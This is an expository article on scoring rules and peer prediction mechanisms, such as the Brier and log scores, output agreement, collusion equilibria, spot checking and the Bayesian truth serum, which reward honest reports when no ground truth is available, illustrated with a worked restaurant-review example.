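# Surrogate scoring rules and peer prediction: paying for honest reports when the true answer is noisy or missing

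## Scoring reports with and without a known answer

Surrogate scoring rules and peer prediction are two families of methods for rewarding honest reports when nobody can check those reports against the truth. Both grew out of the proper scoring rule, an older tool that rewards a forecaster for stating an honest probability but works only once the outcome is known. Economists and computer scientists call the problem of rewarding honesty without a known outcome "information elicitation without verification". It comes up wherever someone relies on other people's judgement, as in product reviews, peer grading in large online courses and long-range forecasts. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that it also applies to the human preference ratings that companies use to align language models.

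### Paying for an honest probability

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. The ground truth, Y, is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A probability report is a number q between 0 and 1, the chance that the forecaster puts on rain. A scoring rule turns the report and the outcome into a payment in money or points. The best-known one is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who in 1950 became the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. In the version where higher is better, it is

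S(q, y) = 1 − (q − y)²

A forecaster who reports 0.7 gets 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it stays dry. Now suppose the forecaster privately believes that the chance of rain is p, and wonders which q to report. The expected score is

E[S(q, Y)] = p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²]

= 1 − p + 2pq − q²

= 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The report enters the last line only through the penalty (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the single best one. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition, under which a rule is strictly proper if only the true belief maximises the expected score. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper.

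Many sensible-looking rules don't reward honest reports. One example is a payment of 1 − |q − y|, where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This rule uses the distance between q and y instead of its square. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 0.58 from reporting 0.7 and 0.70 from reporting 1, so the rule pays for exaggeration. Counting how often a forecaster is on the right side of 50% has a different defect, since a report of 0.51 earns as much as a report of 0.99.

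Lehmann (2024) notes in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that the guarantee holds only for risk-neutral reporters, who care only about their expected score. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a student grades classmates' essays and cares only about the final letter grade. That student may reasonably choose not to report honestly.

Strictly proper rules also let an organiser rank forecasters by their average scores. If p is the real chance of rain, the last line of the derivation gives the expected score of any report, and that score drops with the squared distance between the report and p. Forecasters who are closer to the real chances therefore score higher on average. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) shows that among forecasters who start from the same beliefs, the one who knows more expects the higher score. Liu, Wang and Chen, in *Surrogate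 Scoring Rules*, treat honesty and ranking as separate goals, and want any substitute for a proper scoring rule to achieve both.

The ranking has limits even when every outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only over the same questions, since some questions are easier. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that two strictly proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, however much data comes in. A perfect forecaster should make the same report under both rules, but the rules penalize each kind of mistake by different amounts.

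That disagreement has practical effects. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of one language model on 7,076 questions about news events, changing only the strictly proper rule used as the reward. All five versions beat the untrained model on 965 new questions. The version trained on the Brier score had the lowest average squared error (0.165, against 0.186 before training). The version trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the best calibration, meaning its stated probabilities most closely matched observed frequencies.

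### When the reference errs or never arrives

All of this requires Y. In practice, a scorer compares each report with a reference Z, such as a database entry, a judge's verdict or another person's answer. If the outcome has been verified, Z equals Y. Otherwise, the scorer may have a reference that is sometimes wrong, or no outcome to consult.

Recorded answers are wrong often enough to matter. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, has repeatedly settled questions mistakenly or controversially, and that automated searches for the outcomes of computer-generated questions err 1–5% of the time. If the recorded answer flips with chance η, the forecaster's best report moves from the true belief p to η + (1 − 2η)p, so with 5% of answers flipped, someone who is 98% sure should report about 93%.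 Under the logarithmic score, a near-certain forecast gets a very large penalty if the recorded answer is wrong. In the paper's worked example, where true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a forecaster who keeps every report within certain limits outscores one who reports every probability correctly. At 5% noise, the best limits are roughly 9% and 91%.

Noise in the reference also distorts the ranking of forecasts. It generally favours vaguer forecasts, according to *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024), and it can put the wrong forecast first, according to *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018).

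The second failure is more basic and has several causes. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which gave peer prediction its name, starts with the "quality" of a product, for which no objective outcome exists. A product's breakdown rate is objective, but only its owners know it. On an admissions committee, a member with an effective veto can ensure that a negative rating always matches the result. Other outcomes arrive too late to motivate anyone now. Lehmann adds the effects of a policy that a government decided against, and a forecaster whom a firm pays at the end of the quarter to estimate its risk of bankruptcy. The forecaster maximizes their expected pay by reporting zero, because the firm will pay only if it hasn't gone bankrupt. Finally, checking an answer can take so much work that the reports are no longer useful, as when a teacher re-marks every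 essay that peer graders have marked.

A strictly proper score still rewards honest forecasts when answers are checked only occasionally, because multiplying the score by a positive constant leaves it strictly proper, and the probability of a check is such a constant. So, as Lehmann observes, honest forecasts about whether ten studies will replicate can be rewarded as long as there is some chance that somebody will repeat at least one of them. But a handful of checked answers isn't enough to rank forecasters, because it can't separate the good ones from the lucky ones. *Replication Markets* (2020), a report on a project that collected forecasts about scientific claims, acknowledges that without verified outcomes the project's organisers can't claim much about whether they found the real experts.

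People often give feedback without being paid. Miller and colleagues cite a large sample from 1999 in which eBay users left feedback on more than half of transactions. Payment can still help because forming a careful opinion takes effort that mostly benefits other people, and raters may hold back criticism out of kindness or fear of retaliation.

### Signals, priors and equilibria

An example from Miller and colleagues, with their unnamed product changed to a restaurant, introduces most of the terms the theory needs. The kitchen is either good (H) or poor (L), and before anyone eats there the two are equally likely. Each diner has a good meal (h) or a bad one (l). The chance of a good meal is 85% if the kitchen is good and 45% if it is poor. Each diner then sends a report to a review site, which never learns whether the kitchen is good or poor.

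A signal is what a participant privately observes before reporting, which here is the diner's own meal, h or l. Participants share a common prior when they all start from the same probabilities about truths and signals. Here, every diner starts at fifty-fifty on the kitchen and accepts the figures of 85% and 45%. Before eating, each diner can therefore calculate the chance of a good meal as 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.65.

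Conditional independence is the assumption that signals are related only through the truth. If a diner already knew that the kitchen was poor, hearing about a stranger's bad meal would not change their estimate of how the next guest will find the food. The assumption fails when participants share an irrelevant cue. For example, if essay graders all based their marks on the first word, their marks would agree even if no one read further. Liu and colleagues assume there is no such side information, because when people can coordinate on it, no mechanism can elicit honest predictions without the ground truth.

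An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by being the only one to change, as when everyone drives on the right. It is truthful if everyone reports honestly. A dominant strategy meets a stronger condition, since it is best whatever the others do. For example, a forecaster paid according to the Brier score, using actual rainfall, should report honestly even if every other forecaster lies.

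Much of the field's research concerns the gap between those two ideas. When the payment depends on other people's reports, a diner's reason to be honest usually rests on a belief that others are honest too. Full dominance is impossible because, as Liu and colleagues point out, if everyone else answers without regard to the truth, a payment based on their reports cannot favour an honest answer over a dishonest one.

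### Why paying for agreement fails

When there is no known answer, the obvious approach is to pay people for agreeing with each other, which is called output agreement. Lehmann traces the idea to a computer game that Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004. Two randomly matched players saw the same picture, typed labels for it and scored when their labels matched. The game produced image labels cheaply at a time when AI researchers badly needed them. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) analyses a two-answer version in which a participant receives 1 for matching a peer and 0 otherwise.

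Under this rule the expected payment for an answer is just the chance, in the participant's own estimation, that the peer gives the same one, as *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) spells out. Consider a diner who had a bad meal. The meal lowers the diner's confidence in the kitchen from 50% to about 21%. But even poor kitchens please 45% of their guests, so the chance that the next diner leaves happy is

0.214 × 0.85 + 0.786 × 0.45 ≈ 0.54

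If the next diner reports honestly, a diner who had a bad meal earns 0.46 on average for admitting it and 0.54 for reporting a good meal (h). A diner who had a good meal also reports h, because they put the chance that the next diner has a good meal at 0.71. Once the other disappointed diners report h too, it matches every time, so the incentive to report it grows. Everyone then reports h, and the review site gets no information about the meals.

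A good reputation makes this worse. If diners began 90% confident that the kitchen was good, someone who had a bad meal would still put the chance that the next diner would be happy at 73%. Miller and colleagues describe the same problem for an eBay buyer who has a bad experience with a seller whose record is otherwise stellar. Paying for matching reports rewards people for suppressing the rare complaint, which is the report other buyers most need.

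Output agreement works when signals are what Zhang and colleagues call self-dominating: whatever a participant saw, the peer must be more likely to have seen the same thing than any other particular thing. If poor kitchens pleased only 25% of guests, a diner who had a bad meal would put the chance that the peer also had one at 0.65, and an honest report would have the higher expected payment. When the condition holds, participants don't need a common prior. But it is a strong condition, and it tends to fail for anyone who knows something unusual. Lehmann gives the example of a player who recognises the animal in a picture as an Iberian lynx but types "lynx", because a stranger is unlikely to know more than that. Waggoner and Chen, in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, conclude that the method elicits what participants know in common instead of what each privately saw.

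Frongillo and colleagues found a further problem, which arises even where the condition seems to hold, by dropping the assumption that people see only "high" or "low". In their model, a grader's impression of an essay is a real number, the sum of a quality that all graders perceive and some private noise, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The teacher asks graders to report "high" whenever their impression exceeds 0.1. The condition seems to hold when impressions are grouped into two signals, because a grader above the threshold believes a peer has a 64% chance of being above it too, and a grader below it believes a peer has a 69% chance of being below. But a grader at 0.11 believes a peer has only a 48% chance of being above the threshold, and so does better by reporting "low". If the borderline graders do that, the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, where the next graders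 face the same choice, and it keeps rising until everyone reports "low" regardless of the essay. Only a threshold of exactly zero is stable, and even the slightest error makes that one move too.

Researchers have addressed these failures in two ways. Surrogate scoring rules keep the proper scoring rule but correct for errors in the reference. Someone who knows how often Z errs in each direction can adjust the score so that, on average, it matches the score Y would have given. Peer prediction scores each report against other people's reports, but makes the payment depend on more than whether they match. The two approaches overlap, since a peer's report can serve as the noisy reference.

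## Peer prediction with a known prior, and its uninformative equilibria (2002–2016)

The first peer prediction method applies a proper scoring rule to forecasts of another person's report instead of the true answer. Nobody can check whether a restaurant's kitchen is good, but a review site can score a forecast of what another diner will report. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002), in *Eliciting Honest Feedback in Electronic Markets*, proposed paying each buyer according to how well their report predicts a later buyer's. Most later work starts from the fuller version they published in 2005.

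### From a report to a forecast

The diners don't have to forecast anything themselves. They report h or l, and the site does the arithmetic:

1. Each diner reports a good meal (h) or a bad one (l) without seeing the other reports.
2. The site picks another diner as the first diner's reference rater.
3. Taking the first diner's report as true, the site uses the common prior to calculate the chance that the reference rater had a good meal.
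4. The site scores that probability with a strictly proper rule, treating the reference rater's report as the outcome.

For step 3 the site needs the chance of each pair of meals. With the probabilities from the restaurant example, these are

Pr(hh) = 0.5 × 0.85² + 0.5 × 0.45² = 0.4625

Pr(hl) = Pr(lh) = 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.1875

Pr(ll) = 0.5 × 0.15² + 0.5 × 0.55² = 0.1625

A diner has a good meal with probability 0.65. After a good meal, the chance that the reference rater also had one is therefore Pr(h|h) = 0.4625 / 0.65 ≈ 0.71. After a bad meal it is Pr(h|l) = 0.1875 / 0.35 ≈ 0.54. The site turns a report of h into a 71% forecast and a report of l into a 54% forecast. Under the logarithmic score, the first diner then receives:

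| First diner's report | Forecast that the reference rater reports h | Score if the reference rater reports h | Score if the reference rater reports l |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 71% | −0.34 | −1.24 |
| l | 54% | −0.62 | −0.77 |

Suppose that the reference rater is honest and the first diner had a bad meal. The two possible reports have expected scores of

honest (l): 0.54 × (−0.62) + 0.46 × (−0.77) ≈ −0.69

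dishonest (h): 0.54 × (−0.34) + 0.46 × (−1.24) ≈ −0.75

Miller and colleagues give these figures, though the second is closer to −0.76 without the intermediate rounding. After a good meal, an honest report scores −0.60 and a lie −0.67. A disappointed diner still believes that the next diner will probably be happy. That belief makes output agreement fail, but it does no harm here because a report of l is scored as a prediction of exactly that 54% chance.

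Logarithmic scores are never positive, so a site that wants people to take part would add a constant to every payment, which doesn't change anyone's best report.

### Why honesty is an equilibrium

The general proof requires one condition, which Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. A diner's signal is stochastically relevant to the reference rater's if each value of the diner's signal leads to a different forecast of the reference rater's. In the example the forecasts are 71% and 54%, so the condition holds. It would fail if all kitchens were alike, because a bad meal would then be bad luck and would not help predict anyone else's. When products differ, the condition fails only by numerical coincidence.

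Now write g(r|s) for the probability that the reference rater has signal r when the diner has signal s. Suppose the reference rater reports honestly. A diner with signal s who reports a makes the site enter the forecast g(·|a), and expects a score of

Σ g(r|s) × R(r, g(·|a)), summed over the possible reports r,

where R is the scoring rule. Since R is strictly proper, this is highest only when the forecast g(·|a) equals the diner's real belief g(·|s). By stochastic relevance, only the report a = s produces that forecast. Honesty is therefore the single best reply to an honest reference rater. The same goes for every diner, so honesty all round is a strict equilibrium. The loss from lying can be small. Under the Brier score it is (0.71 − 0.54)², or about 0.03.

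Small differences in average score make effort expensive to reward. Under the logarithmic score, a diner who ignores the meal does best by reporting h and averages −0.66, while a diner who reports honestly on the meal averages −0.63. Miller and colleagues show that multiplying all the scores by a large enough constant makes any fixed effort worthwhile. But if the effort of forming a careful opinion costs a diner $1, the constant in this example has to be about $42 per point, which puts the best and worst payments about $38 apart.

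The proof also assumes that the site's forecast is the one the diner would make. With the logarithmic score, a diner expects to earn more by reporting h whenever they put the chance of an h from the reference rater above about 63%. A diner who had a bad meal but knows that two friends had good ones puts that chance at 65%, and so gains by reporting h. Miller and colleagues suggest asking raters to report such extra information separately. They also suggest estimating the prior from past ratings, which a large site could do but a new one couldn't.

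Real meals also come in more than two kinds. Miller and colleagues prove that if there are only two types of product, a site can divide a continuous range of impressions into intervals that raters will report honestly. But the site can't choose the divisions freely, because the problem with borderline raters that Frongillo and colleagues found in output agreement also generally affects other mechanisms designed for two signals.

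### When everyone reports h

Suppose all the diners agree to report h whatever they eat. Every forecast is then 71% and every reference rater reports h, so each diner earns ln 0.71 = −0.34, more than the −0.63 that honest diners average. Nobody gains by leaving the agreement, since a lone report of l earns −0.62.

This equilibrium is uninformative, meaning that reports don't depend on signals. Always reporting l is another uninformative equilibrium, but it pays only −0.77. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) calls better-paid uninformative equilibria the field's "Achilles heel".

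Jurca and Faltings (2009) explain in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* that the flaw affects every payment scheme with two possible reports and a single reference report, not just the logarithmic score. To make honesty strictly best, a scheme must pay more for h than for l when the reference report is h, and more for l than for h when it is l. Everyone reporting h is therefore an equilibrium, and so is everyone reporting l. Honest raters sometimes disagree, and each mismatch pays less than matching the same reference report would have. The average honest payment is thus below a weighted average of the two matching payments, so at least one of these equilibria pays more than honesty.

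Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, found all the equilibria of the two-signal method, of which there are always between seven and nine. By their formulas, the restaurant example has seven under the logarithmic score: honesty, the two constant reports and four in which diners randomise. In one of those four, satisfied diners report h, disappointed diners also report h about a fifth of the time, and everyone averages −0.59. That is again higher than the average for honesty, so ruling out the constant reports wouldn't be enough to make honesty the highest-scoring equilibrium.

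Miller and colleagues recognize the risk of collusion. They point out that a site with at least three raters can balance its budget by charging each rater another rater's score, and that the raters then can't all gain by colluding. In the example, always reporting h would pay zero on average, the same as honest reporting. But it would still be an equilibrium, and diners wouldn't need to form an opinion.

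### Repairs that use the prior

Jurca and Faltings replace the single reference report with at least three, so the scheme needs at least four raters. They pay for near-agreement instead of unanimity, because even a very good restaurant disappoints some customers. A rater earns money when all but one of the other reports match their own.

With the restaurant's numbers, the site could pay 4 for reporting l and 3 for reporting h, but only if exactly two of the other three diners gave the same answer. A disappointed diner expects 1.33 from reporting l and 1.00 from reporting h. A satisfied one expects 0.98 from h and 0.72 from l. If everyone always reports h, each diner matches all three others, so nobody earns anything. The site adds a tiny reward for a diner who disagrees with three matching reports, so breaking the agreement is profitable. Honesty is then the only equilibrium in which all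 the diners follow the same non-random strategy.

The guarantee weakens as colluders become better organised. Suppose four diners agree that three will always report h and the fourth will always report l. Each of the three then has exactly two matching reports and earns 3 every time. The fourth earns almost nothing but would earn nothing by switching to h, so the arrangement is stable. Jurca and Faltings prove that some such equilibrium always exists when raters can take different roles. They answer that the fourth diner has no reason to join, since everyone reporting honestly would earn that diner about 1.1. This holds only if the other three can't share their winnings with the fourth, and no payment scheme helps if one person controls all four accounts.

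A variant of the scheme gives the tiny reward for unanimity instead of dissent. Always reporting h and always reporting l become equilibria again, but they pay almost nothing. If at least one of the four raters is certain to be honest, honest reporting is the only equilibrium for the other three.

No payment scheme can ensure honest reports if raters discuss their reports after their meals. Suppose a diner knows what the other three will report. To get an honest report, the site would have to pay more for l than for h if the diner's meal was bad, and more for h than for l if it was good. It can't do both, because the other three reports are the same in either case.

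Jurca and Faltings considered only raters who don't randomise. Kong and colleagues dropped that restriction and made honesty pay more than the bad equilibria instead of trying to eliminate them. They do this in two stages. First, they choose a scoring rule under which honesty pays more than every other equilibrium where reports depend on signals. One of their payment tables, applied to the restaurant, pays 1 for matching on l, 0.59 for matching on h and nothing for a mismatch, which resembles output agreement with a larger payment for the rarer answer. Honesty pays 0.437 on average, compared with 0.426 for the best other equilibrium in which reports depend on the meals.

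Always reporting l still pays 1 under this table, so the second stage penalizes each diner whenever all the other diners give the same report. Diners can't affect their own penalty, so it doesn't change their incentives. With 22 diners and a penalty of 0.6, always reporting l pays 0.40. Honest diners still average 0.427 because they rarely incur the penalty: the chance that the other 21 all had good meals is under 2%.

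Honest reporting pays only slightly more than the alternatives. The site has to know the prior, and the two signals can't be equally common. There must also be enough raters that they rarely all agree by chance. In an example from the paper, where the chance of a positive signal is between 50% and 90%, at most 30 raters are needed. With only two raters, it is impossible to make honesty pay more than every alternative.

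### What changes when the organiser doesn't know the prior

Most organisers don't have these probabilities. An earlier result showed that if raters each report one signal about one task, and the organiser doesn't know their beliefs, no payment scheme makes honesty an equilibrium in general. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2017) examines how much dishonesty an organiser then has to accept. It shows that the number of dishonest reports must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of raters, but their share of all reports can still shrink towards zero.

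They also give a scheme that reaches this limit. Raters arrive in small groups, and the organiser pays them for matching answers, with a larger payment for matching on an answer that is rare under a trial set of probabilities. If those probabilities are badly wrong, everyone who answers strategically gives the same answer. The organiser therefore tries different sets on different groups and increasingly uses the ones that produce the most disagreement. The organiser needs some knowledge of how finely to space the trial values, but this is far less than knowing the full prior.

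An organiser who doesn't know the prior is also vulnerable to relabelling, in which all the raters swap h and l but otherwise report faithfully. In the restaurant example, a site that knows the prior can prevent this. If everyone else has swapped, a disappointed diner expects a logarithmic score of −0.82 for swapping too and reporting h, but −0.70 for reporting l, so swapping is not an equilibrium.

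Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, prove that an organiser without that knowledge can't make honesty reliably pay more than relabelling. The proof compares two towns. In town A, the restaurant has the probabilities used so far. Town B has the same probabilities, but with good and bad meals swapped. If diners in A are honest and diners in B swap their answers, both towns produce the same pattern of reports, so an organiser who can't tell the towns apart must pay them the same. Likewise, swapping in A pays the same as honesty in B. If honesty paid strictly more than swapping in A, swapping would therefore pay strictly more than honesty in B.

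An organiser can therefore promise, at most, that honesty pays as well as relabelling and better than everything else across all priors. Kong and Schoenebeck's Disagreement Mechanism comes close. It asks each rater for a signal and a forecast of the other raters' signals. Individual payments reward agreement between raters who report the same signal, while a collective payment grows with the difference between the forecasts of raters who report different signals. Colluders who all say h lose the collective payment because their forecasts no longer differ. Honesty pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, except relabelling. Kong and Schoenebeck consider relabelling unnatural and risky because it takes extreme coordination.

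### Cheap signals and spot checks

Raters may be able to coordinate their reports without conspiring if they can all see the same irrelevant feature. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue this in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, using the example of students who grade each other's essays. Reading an essay properly takes effort, but a glance shows its length, its formatting and whether it is full of grammatical errors, and every other grader can see these too. Earlier theory assumed that each grader has just one signal per essay. In this paper's model, each grader has two, one about quality that takes effort to obtain and another that takes almost none and may be unrelated to quality.

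They prove that no "universal" mechanism, meaning one that works without knowledge of the prior and for any group of at least three graders, can guarantee that honest reporting of the costly signal is the best-paid equilibrium. For every such mechanism, there are cases in which all the graders would prefer a different equilibrium. This is because the free signal could happen to follow the same probabilities as the costly one, including how often two graders see the same thing. Reports based on a glance would then look exactly like reports based on careful reading, so graders could earn the same with less effort by only glancing.

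The theorem covers the schemes that compare reports across many tasks, some of which pay more for honesty than for a constant answer. It doesn't cover the 2005 method or the repairs that use the prior. Both repairs offer some protection because they pay badly for unanimity, and diners who all rated restaurants by the tablecloths would always be unanimous. But the argument about matching probabilities doesn't depend on what the organiser knows. If a cue took no effort to observe and followed the restaurant's joint probabilities, reporting it would earn exactly what honest reports of the meals earn.

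One remedy is to check some of the answers. A teaching assistant grades a random fraction of the essays, and the reward for a student who graded one of those essays depends on agreement with the assistant. For the unchecked essays, the organiser can either use peer prediction or pay everyone a fixed amount. Gao and colleagues find that the fixed payment needs no more checking than peer prediction.

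Suppose that careful reading earns 0.5 more than glancing on a checked essay and costs 0.1 in effort. With a fixed payment on the rest, careful reading is worthwhile once 0.5p is at least 0.1, where p is the fraction checked. That is 20%, and it holds whatever the other students do. Now use peer prediction on the unchecked essays. Students who all glance agree perfectly, and suppose this earns them 0.2 more per essay than honest graders get, since careful readers sometimes differ. The honest equilibrium is the better paid only if

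0.5p − 0.1 − 0.2(1 − p) ≥ 0

which requires checking about 43% of the essays. The organiser could instead add checks until glancing stops being an equilibrium. That is no cheaper, because a student who starts reading carefully while everyone else glances gives up the reward for agreeing with them.

The theorem assumes that, with no checking and no cost of effort, glancing is an equilibrium that the students prefer to honesty. Gao and colleagues show that all the universal mechanisms they know of satisfy this assumption if the free signal takes each possible value equally often. For mechanisms that also collect forecasts, the scoring rule must meet one further requirement. The paper's comparison counts only the number of checks, because Gao and colleagues assume that grades and points cost the organiser nothing. They used spot checks with a fixed payment in a large class over three years and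 report that it worked well. They also cite a 2014 laboratory study in which participants settled on uninformative equilibria, while other experiments had found honest reporting.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They object that Gao and colleagues fix the reward for a checked answer, although doubling it would halve the checking needed. They also object that Gao and colleagues add up payments across tasks, although a tournament that pays raters by rank usually buys more effort for the same money. And they argue that the theorem's condition comes close to assuming its conclusion, because a mechanism that pays more for glancing even when effort is free is already no better than having no checks.

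To measure how well peer prediction motivates raters, they simulated 500 labelling tasks with five raters each, using error rates from a real crowdsourcing dataset. When raters put in moderate effort, output agreement motivated them about as well as checking more than 60% of the answers. At low effort it was much less effective, because each rater's peers were mostly guessing.

The simulation doesn't settle the argument about cheap signals, however. Its raters always report what they see, and those who make no effort guess independently, so they have no shared cue to coordinate on. The objection about the size of rewards doesn't settle it either, because larger rewards also reduce the checking that the fixed-payment scheme needs. Xu and colleagues accept that cheap signals may still be "a very strong critique". Their example is people who label language models' answers and can judge whether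 an answer sounds authoritative far more easily than whether it is true.

*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* also accepts the criticism that earlier mechanisms can pay more for worse information. Its alternative, as Xu and colleagues describe it, relies on careful raters also being able to see the low-effort signals. It pays them for correctly predicting what less careful raters will report, so they earn extra for their effort even when low-effort signals agree more often than high-effort ones.

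## The Bayesian truth serum (2004–2017)

An organiser who doesn't know what raters expect of one another can ask them, as the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec proposed in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. The predictions replace the prior that the method of Miller and colleagues requires. The impossibility result for organisers who don't know the raters' beliefs doesn't apply here, because it covers only raters who report just a signal.

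The truth serum suits questions about opinions or past behaviour, where only the respondent knows the right answer. Researchers have since used it to pay survey respondents, and Prelec's laboratory at MIT has applied it to artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts.

### An answer and a prediction

The score has two parts. The first, the information score, depends on the respondent's answer:

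information score = ln(actual share giving that answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

An answer earns a positive score if it is more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 30% of respondents answer yes and everyone predicted 20%. A yes earns ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41, and a no earns ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13, even though most people answered no. When predictions differ, the organiser divides by their geometric mean.

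The second part, the prediction score, depends on the respondent's prediction:

prediction score = Σ actual share × ln(predicted share / actual share), summed over the answers

An exact prediction scores zero and any other scores less. In the example, everyone gets 0.3 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.7 × ln(0.8/0.7) ≈ −0.03. This scoring rule is the logarithmic score with a different baseline, so respondents do best by reporting what they expect.

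The organiser multiplies the prediction score by a positive weight, then adds the two parts. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that with a weight of 1, the respondents' totals add up to zero whatever they report. In the example, each yes gets 0.38 and each no gets −0.16, so the 30% who said yes together gain what the 70% who said no lose.

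### Why honesty is an equilibrium

In the restaurant example, suppose many diners answer and everyone predicts honestly. A diner who had a bad meal expects 46% of diners to have had one, while a satisfied diner expects only 29%. The disappointed diner therefore expects the average prediction of bad meals to fall between 29% and 46%, below their own 46%. Similarly, a satisfied diner expects 71% of meals to be good, but expects the average prediction of good meals to fall between 54% and 71%. People who share a prior treat their own experience as evidence about everyone else's, so each of them should think their own opinion is more common than others predict.

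The information scores bear this out. If the kitchen is poor, 45% of diners report h. The geometric mean of the predictions for h is about 61%, so h earns ln(0.45/0.61) ≈ −0.30. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Answer | Score if the kitchen is good | Score if it is poor | Expected by a satisfied diner | Expected by a disappointed diner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.22 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.19 |
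| l | −0.73 | 0.38 | −0.34 | 0.15 |

Satisfied diners do better by reporting h, and disappointed ones by reporting l. A proof that this always happens takes four steps. In the proof, w(k) is the share of diners who get signal k from the actual kitchen, and g(k|j) is the share that an honest diner with signal j predicts for k.

1. If everyone else is honest, a share w(k) of diners report k, and a fraction w(j) of them predict g(k|j). The information score for reporting k is therefore Σ w(j) × ln[w(k) / g(k|j)], summed over the signals j.
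2. By Bayes' rule, w(k) / g(k|j) equals Pr(kitchen | j and k) / Pr(kitchen | j), where "kitchen" stands for the kitchen's actual type.
3. The score is therefore the average, over the other diners' signals j, of ln Pr(kitchen | j and k) − ln Pr(kitchen | j). The report k affects only the first term. That term is the logarithmic score for a forecast of the kitchen's type by someone who knows one other diner's signal and believes the report.
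4. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so the best report is the one that makes this forecast match the diner's own belief. That is the honest report, as long as different signals lead to different beliefs.

In effect, the organiser pays each diner as if somebody could inspect the kitchen.

Step 1 of the proof needs a large population, so that the share of diners reporting h settles at the kitchen's true rate and no single diner's answer or prediction noticeably changes the averages. Steps 1 and 2 both need the common prior, because the other diners' predictions have to be the same numbers that this diner would calculate. If a disappointed diner instead thinks the others are too gloomy and will predict 60% bad meals, but still expects the actual share to be 46%, then l looks rarer than predicted and reporting h pays better. Step 2 also assumes conditional independence, meaning that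 the chance of k depends only on the kitchen.

### The equilibria that remain

Suppose diners ignore their meals, toss a coin to choose between h and l, and predict an even split. Each answer is as common as predicted, so both earn ln 1 = 0, and the accurate predictions incur no penalty. Nobody can gain by changing their answer or prediction, so this is an uninformative equilibrium. With a weight of 1, it and honest reporting both pay zero on average.

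Giving the prediction score a lower weight helps. If the organiser halves it, honest diners average about 0.04 while coin-tossers still get nothing. Mytsyk and colleagues, who use the truth serum to train a language model, prove that a whole group that agrees on one rule for choosing answers can't earn a higher information score than it would by being honest. But the lower weight also means the totals no longer add up to zero, so a group can win money from the organiser. If everyone reports h and predicts that only 1% will do so, each earns 4.6 for the answer and loses 2.3 for the prediction. A group that could enforce this agreement would profit from it, although it isn't an equilibrium, because each diner would gain by predicting accurately.

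Relabelling also remains a problem. If all diners swap h and l in both their answers and their predictions, every score stays the same. Kong and Schoenebeck's argument about the two towns shows that an organiser who doesn't know the prior can't avoid this.

### A version for three or more people

The truth serum can fail in small groups. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) proves that with three people, honesty may not be an equilibrium and an honest person can expect to lose money. Prelec's formula for finite groups compares each respondent with every other and leaves both out of the averages. It also adds one to each answer's count so that no share is zero. With three diners, only one report remains to be averaged, and the formula treats the share reporting h as either 67% or 33%.

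In a group of three, a satisfied diner does better by reporting l than by honestly reporting h. If the remaining diner also had a good meal, that diner predicts 71% for h but the formula records 67%. If the remaining diner had a bad meal, the prediction is 54% and the formula records 33%. In both cases h is recorded as less common than predicted, which lowers the score for reporting it. The expected information score per comparison is 0.21 for l and −0.18 for h. With the restaurant's probabilities, a satisfied diner's honest answer has the higher expected score once there are seven diners. An organiser can't work out this threshold without knowing the prior, which the truth serum was meant to make unnecessary.

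There is a further practical problem. Someone who predicts 0% for an answer that others give gets an infinitely bad score.

Witkowski and Parkes's robust version collects the same two reports but scores them differently. For each diner, the organiser picks two others, a reference and a peer:

1. The organiser takes the reference's prediction y, the share of diners expected to report h.
2. The organiser moves y up if the diner reported h and down if the diner reported l. The distance is the smaller of y and 1 − y, which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Witkowski and Parkes call the result a shadow forecast.
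3. The organiser applies the Brier score to the shadow forecast, with the peer's answer as the outcome. This is the information score.
4. The organiser applies the Brier score to the diner's own prediction in the same way, and adds the two scores.

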